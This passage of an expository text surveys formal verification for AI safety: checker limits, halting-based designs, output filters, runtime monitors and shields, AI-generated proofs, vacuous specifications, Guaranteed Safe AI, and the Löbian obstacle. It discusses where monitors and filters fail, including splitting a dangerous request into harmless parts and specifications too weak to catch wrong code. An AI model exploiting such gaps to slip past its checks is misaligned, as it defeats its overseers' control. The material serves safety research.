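All these guarantees depend on someone writing down what counts as a bad output. In ACAS Xu this takes a line or two, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and the output is one of five pieces of advice. The checkers in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments show how much harder it is for text:

- **Privacy.** A reply fails if it contains one of 3,294 real email addresses. This rule is exact, but it misses every other kind of private information.
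- **Insecure code.** A reply fails if it matches one of a list of patterns. Security depends on what code does, so by Rice's theorem the patterns are bound to be wrong about some programs.
- **Toxicity.** A reply fails if a neural network called Detoxify gives it, or any opening part of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The proof then concerns the score and not the harm. Polite instructions for poisoning someone might well pass.

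Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that their guarantees are only as good as the checker. A better checker would help, but no checker that reads only the reply can be right every time, because the same paragraph about pesticides may help a farmer or a poisoner. Someone can also ask for a dangerous procedure in ten parts, each harmless on its own.

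A specification that covers consequences has to include a model of the world, and that model is approximate even for simple physical systems. One competition benchmark involves verifying that a network keeps a small drone stable. The benchmark represents the drone's motion with a second neural network trained to imitate it, so a proof covers the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. In another benchmark, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A proof shows that the estimate is close to the request, but if the second network is wrong, the picture could be too. People can measure how a drone moves and improve the imitation, but they have no comparable way to find out everything that might follow from a piece of advice.

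People also disagree about what an AI system should do. Großmann points out that human values conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. A specification that was right when developers proved a system safe may be wrong a few years later. One proposal is to let a fair process choose the principles instead of looking for a single correct set of values. That could settle whose principles apply, but someone would still have to translate them into a formula that a verifier can use.

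Narrower rules, such as limits on which files an agent may open or how much money it may spend, avoid much of this difficulty. They don't rule out all harm, but a program can check whether the agent has obeyed them.

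## Systems built so that they can be checked

Developers who control an AI system's design can make the system easier to check by building it from restricted parts, checking each of its actions before it happens, or requiring that it come with a proof.

### Programs that always halt

The simplest restriction is to allow only loops of the form "repeat this n times", with n fixed before the loop starts. Every program in such a language halts. Coq and Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier) also accept a repeated step if some quantity falls every time and cannot fall forever. Euclid's algorithm, for instance, keeps replacing a pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b. The second number falls each time and never goes below 0, so the loop must end.

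A step limit guarantees that a program halts, without any proof. The Ethereum blockchain, which runs programs written by strangers, charges a fee called gas for each instruction. When a program's gas runs out, Ethereum stops it and undoes its changes. The limit also stops programs that would have finished with a little more time.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, proposed designing AI systems on this principle. They accept that by Rice's theorem no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but they argue that a developer could start from a finite set of models and operations proven to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Infinitely many aligned systems could be built this way. A longer version appeared in the journal Scientific Reports as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability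 of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

If two programs always halt, running one after the other also halts. For example, each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so a stack of layers does too, and it always halts. But programs that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A program that encrypts files and a program that deletes old encryption keys may both be harmless, but running one after the other can destroy a company's records.

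Their most practical suggestion is an output filter. Suppose a judge J takes an input i and an output o and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The model M computes o = M(i). If J returns "true", the system releases o. Otherwise, it releases a stock output that J accepts. J therefore accepts everything the system releases, however large and obscure M is. Nobody has to verify M, which only needs to halt, and a step limit can ensure that.

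As with the toxicity checker described earlier, the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining a judge the main practical difficulty. The filter also needs a fallback output that is always safe. A chatbot can decline to answer, but declining to steer isn't a safe fallback for an autopilot, because the aircraft is still flying.

Loops can undo the guarantee. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token but could produce tokens forever, so developers cap their number. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may have no cap. If the judge evaluates only finished outputs, it cannot evaluate an agent that runs forever. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that eventually forces the agent into one of a few final states. Their example of a tractable limit is 2^80 steps, but that many steps would take about 38 million years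 at a billion steps a second.

They also suggest reducing the reward as running time increases, until the system always gets more reward by stopping than by continuing. This gives the system an incentive to stop, but only the counter forces it to.

Some researchers argue that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if the system has a fixed step limit, because it can then read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to check. Halting without a fixed limit is not enough. For example, a program could take an input n, run some Turing machine for n steps, and output something harmful if the machine has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if the Turing machine never halts, which is undecidable in general.

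Even with a limit, checking all the cases may be intractable. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, since it can do something terrible before it halts.

### Checking each action before it happens

The output filter is a simple runtime monitor, a program that watches another program run and intervenes when necessary. It reads each command before it is sent and blocks the forbidden ones, so no program it monitors can send a forbidden command. No verifier can confirm, for every well-behaved program, that it will never send one. The monitor avoids this limit because it only has to check the next action, not predict the whole run.

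In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider analyzed what such monitors can enforce if they see only the current run and can only let it continue or stop it. They can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A monitor has to decide after finitely many steps, and it may stop a run only if every possible continuation would violate the property. It therefore can't enforce "every request eventually gets an answer", because no finite run violates that. It also can't enforce "the output reveals nothing about the password", because that depends on what the program would have done with a different password.

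A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either, because it must be able to compute whether the next action breaks the rule. It can easily test "Never open a file outside this folder", but not "Never start a program that will delete the records", since by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will delete them. A developer can instead let the new program start and have the monitor check its actions as well.

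A monitor that looks only one step ahead may also act too late. Suppose that a neural network drives a cart towards a wall. At each step it can raise the cart's speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and the cart then moves that many squares. From speed v, a cart that brakes as hard as it can travels another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 squares. If the cart is moving at speed 3 and has six squares left, the choices are:

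| Choice | New speed | Squares left | Squares needed to stop | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 4 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Keep speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Slow down | 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes |

Speeding up does not make the cart hit the wall in this step, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would allow it. The cart would then crash no matter what the network did next.

A shield avoids this by computing in advance the states from which the cart can stay safe forever. It starts with the set of all states that are not crashes and removes any state in which every action might lead out of the set. It repeats this until no such state remains. During the run, it blocks every action that might lead out of the set. Each state in the set has at least one safe action, so the shield can always substitute one for a blocked action. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the method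 for learning systems in 2018.

Shielding works for networks far too large to verify, because it doesn't require analyzing their internals. But like model checking, it needs a finite model of the surroundings, and that model may be inaccurate. For example, a cart on a wet floor may not brake as the model predicts.

### Proofs that travel with the program

Monitoring takes time during the run, and it may interrupt a task halfway. George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, moves the check to before the program starts. It works roughly like this:

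1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety rule, for example that programs may read only from their own part of the memory.
2. A supplier sends a program, together with invariants for its loops and a formal proof.
3. The owner's computer reads through the program and generates a formula that is true only if every run obeys the rule.
4. A proof checker confirms that the supplier's proof proves exactly this formula. The program can then run at full speed without a monitor.

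The owner does not have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer generates the formula from the altered code. It rejects the program unless the proof still proves that formula, in which case the altered program is safe too.

This division of labour suits AI systems, which are good at finding proofs but hard to trust. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because a checker will almost certainly reject an invalid one. The bugs that AI models found in Lean's kernel in 2026 make this look a little optimistic, but a checker is small enough for people to repair.

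Such proofs were long rare because they took so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a compiler for the language C, among the most notable successes. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and CompCert comes with a Coq proof that it does this correctly. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler.

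### Software that AI writes and proves

AI has quickly changed how verified software is written. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 26.8% in Lean. Dafny's integers have no size limit, while a proof in Verus has to show that no number overflows its fixed storage size. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that models working in Lean often cited theorems that do not exist.

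DafnyBench, an easier test, takes existing programs, removes the hints that a verifier needs, and asks a model to restore them. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not test whether models can repair a specification or construct proofs within a large body of code.

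By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software, and that Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

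A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, because it defines what to run and what counts as a failure. A proof can extend the test from the inputs tried to every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs rely on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

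OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the work, adds that the proofs are in Rocq, formerly called Coq. They total about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat.

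Most of these proofs only rule out crashes and similar faults, so a library could satisfy them and still return wrong answers. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard, which is a stronger result.

Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. The security company Zellic did the same for x86, a type of processor that is more widely used and harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about one complete Linux program, from start to finish, which Leip believes is the first of its kind to appear.

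### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

When an AI also writes the specification, a proof may establish very little. Dafny programmers state what a procedure must achieve in an "ensures" clause. Without one, the verifier checks little more than that the code is well formed and terminates.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens. They ran an existing method for generating verified Python code with the model Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks:

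| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted attempts with any "ensures" clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted attempts with a clause that uses the specification's definitions | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The last row is a rough measure because a clause can be meaningful without using those definitions. The method also included no instruction to write such clauses, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting acceptance as if it meant correctness. Still, about nine in ten "verified" programs had no general statement of what they were supposed to compute.

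Having a clause is not enough either. Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least 0. A program that always returns 0 would pass, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7. Vempaty and colleagues built their own system to always require a clause tied to the specification, but 11.5% of its verified solutions still failed hidden tests on a benchmark of 208 Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another with 687. If the tests and tools were sound, the specifications for those failed solutions missed part of the task.

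In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these 52 into Python and ran the usual tests, only six passed. The proofs covered whether the programs gave the right answer but not how fast they ran, and 44 ran out of time. The other two ran out of memory.

A proof checker cannot catch errors in a specification, because the proofs are still correct. People can test a specification on examples, as they test programs, or read it, which is easier than reading 600,000 lines of proof.

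### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
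- a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain a black box. If it proposes a plan for running a power grid, the verifier only has to check the plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The ranking runs from using no model, through simulators that nobody understands and models that experts have audited, to models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics. The highest rank is for guarantees that hold in every possible world and so need no model. Such a guarantee is possible for "never sends more than 1,000 characters" but not for "never injures anyone".

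The case for building systems that can be checked draws on the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory, they brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that models of bridges give estimates, not guarantees. Proofs are about symbols, and Dickson thinks the step from symbols to the world is where verification is weakest. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not crash the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof did not show that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about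 50% to 40%.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected that such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

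One reader replied to Dickson that the proposals involve narrower questions. A DNA synthesiser that provably refuses to make certain pathogens has to recognise them, but it doesn't have to simulate a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but such a synthesiser might still make a new one. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the synthesiser on the bench matches the one in the proof and has no defect or hidden back door, which would require continued inspection.

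Nora Ammann, who worked on a British research programme based on these ideas, defended them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, as in abstract interpretation. For example, the claim that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and, if the two differ, hand control to a simpler, more cautious system.

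This works if the over-approximation is tight enough. A robot can treat a person as something that may move in any direction up to a certain speed, and keep its distance. But if the model allows people to do anything with advice, no advice is provably harmless. A guarantee against manipulation would require a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct one.

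Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. ε also has to be estimated from observation, so the guarantee still relies on past experience, even though it was meant to reduce that reliance.

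They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but a guarantee requires a model that is right about every plan the verifier might approve, while such an AI only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works.

They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. This point is harder to dispute. Writing an assumption down lets other people check it, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

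The British programme, Safeguarded AI, has since moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models had improved so fast that funding specialised ones no longer made sense. The programme would instead expand its toolkit for producing and checking proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA's revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes fleets of AI agents using the toolkit.

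ARIA gave the speed of AI progress, not Dickson's criticism, as its reason. But a firewall is also much better suited to proof than a power grid, because its inputs and outputs are data. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomed this kind of work, but denied that it could replace research on making AI systems themselves safe.

### Trusting a successor

When an AI system adopts successors only after proving them safe, the proof is hardest for a successor that is more capable than its designer. The designer cannot foresee what the successor will do, and may know only how it will choose, for example that it will act only after proving the action safe. A designer that uses the same formal system as this successor cannot prove that it deserves trust, even though this seems obvious.

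The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Let T′ be T with "P is false" as an extra axiom. Then T′ proves that T does not prove P.
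2. If T does not prove P, T′ is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "P is false" would amount to proving P in T. T′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So T′ is inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

Now let S(a) mean "action a is safe", and suppose the successor performs an action only if T proves S(a). To approve all its future actions in advance, the designer would have to prove □S(a) → S(a) for every a. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If T proves only truths, the designer cannot give this approval. It could still check each action separately, but the successor would then have to wait for approval each time, which would make it little improvement over the designer.

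Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013 and looked for ways around it. One way is to use a stronger system to justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But each generation uses a weaker system than the last, and after a hundred generations the agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor this way.

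In one construction, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff replaced the hundred with a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Each agent accepts a successor whose proofs hold with κ − 1 in place of κ, so all generations can use the same rules. But the proofs guarantee nothing if κ is 0, and the agent has to assume that κ is large enough.

An agent that trusts its later versions too much can put off a task forever, as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It can press the button today or leave it to tomorrow's version, which it trusts to do so. Since both options seem certain to succeed, it may as well wait. Tomorrow's version reasons in the same way, and no version ever presses the button. A deadline solves the problem, because the last version has no successor to leave the job to. A deadline also limits the number of generations,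 so a long enough chain of weaker and weaker systems will work.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, which uses probability in place of proof. It gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it day by day. The method treats these probabilities as market prices, and requires that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement, and that any such algorithm learns to trust its own later judgements, so that if it expects to give a statement a high probability in future, it gives it a high probability now. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because a high probability leaves room for error.

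The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. It also learns to trust later stages of itself, whereas a designer usually has to judge a successor that works differently.

Mathematicians are in a similar position to the designer, since they trust their axioms even though they cannot prove from those axioms that everything provable from them is true. An AI system can avoid the obstacle by proving a weaker claim about its successor, such as that all the successor's commands go through a particular monitor. That proof depends on the successor's code, and it holds whether or not the successor's reasoning is trustworthy.
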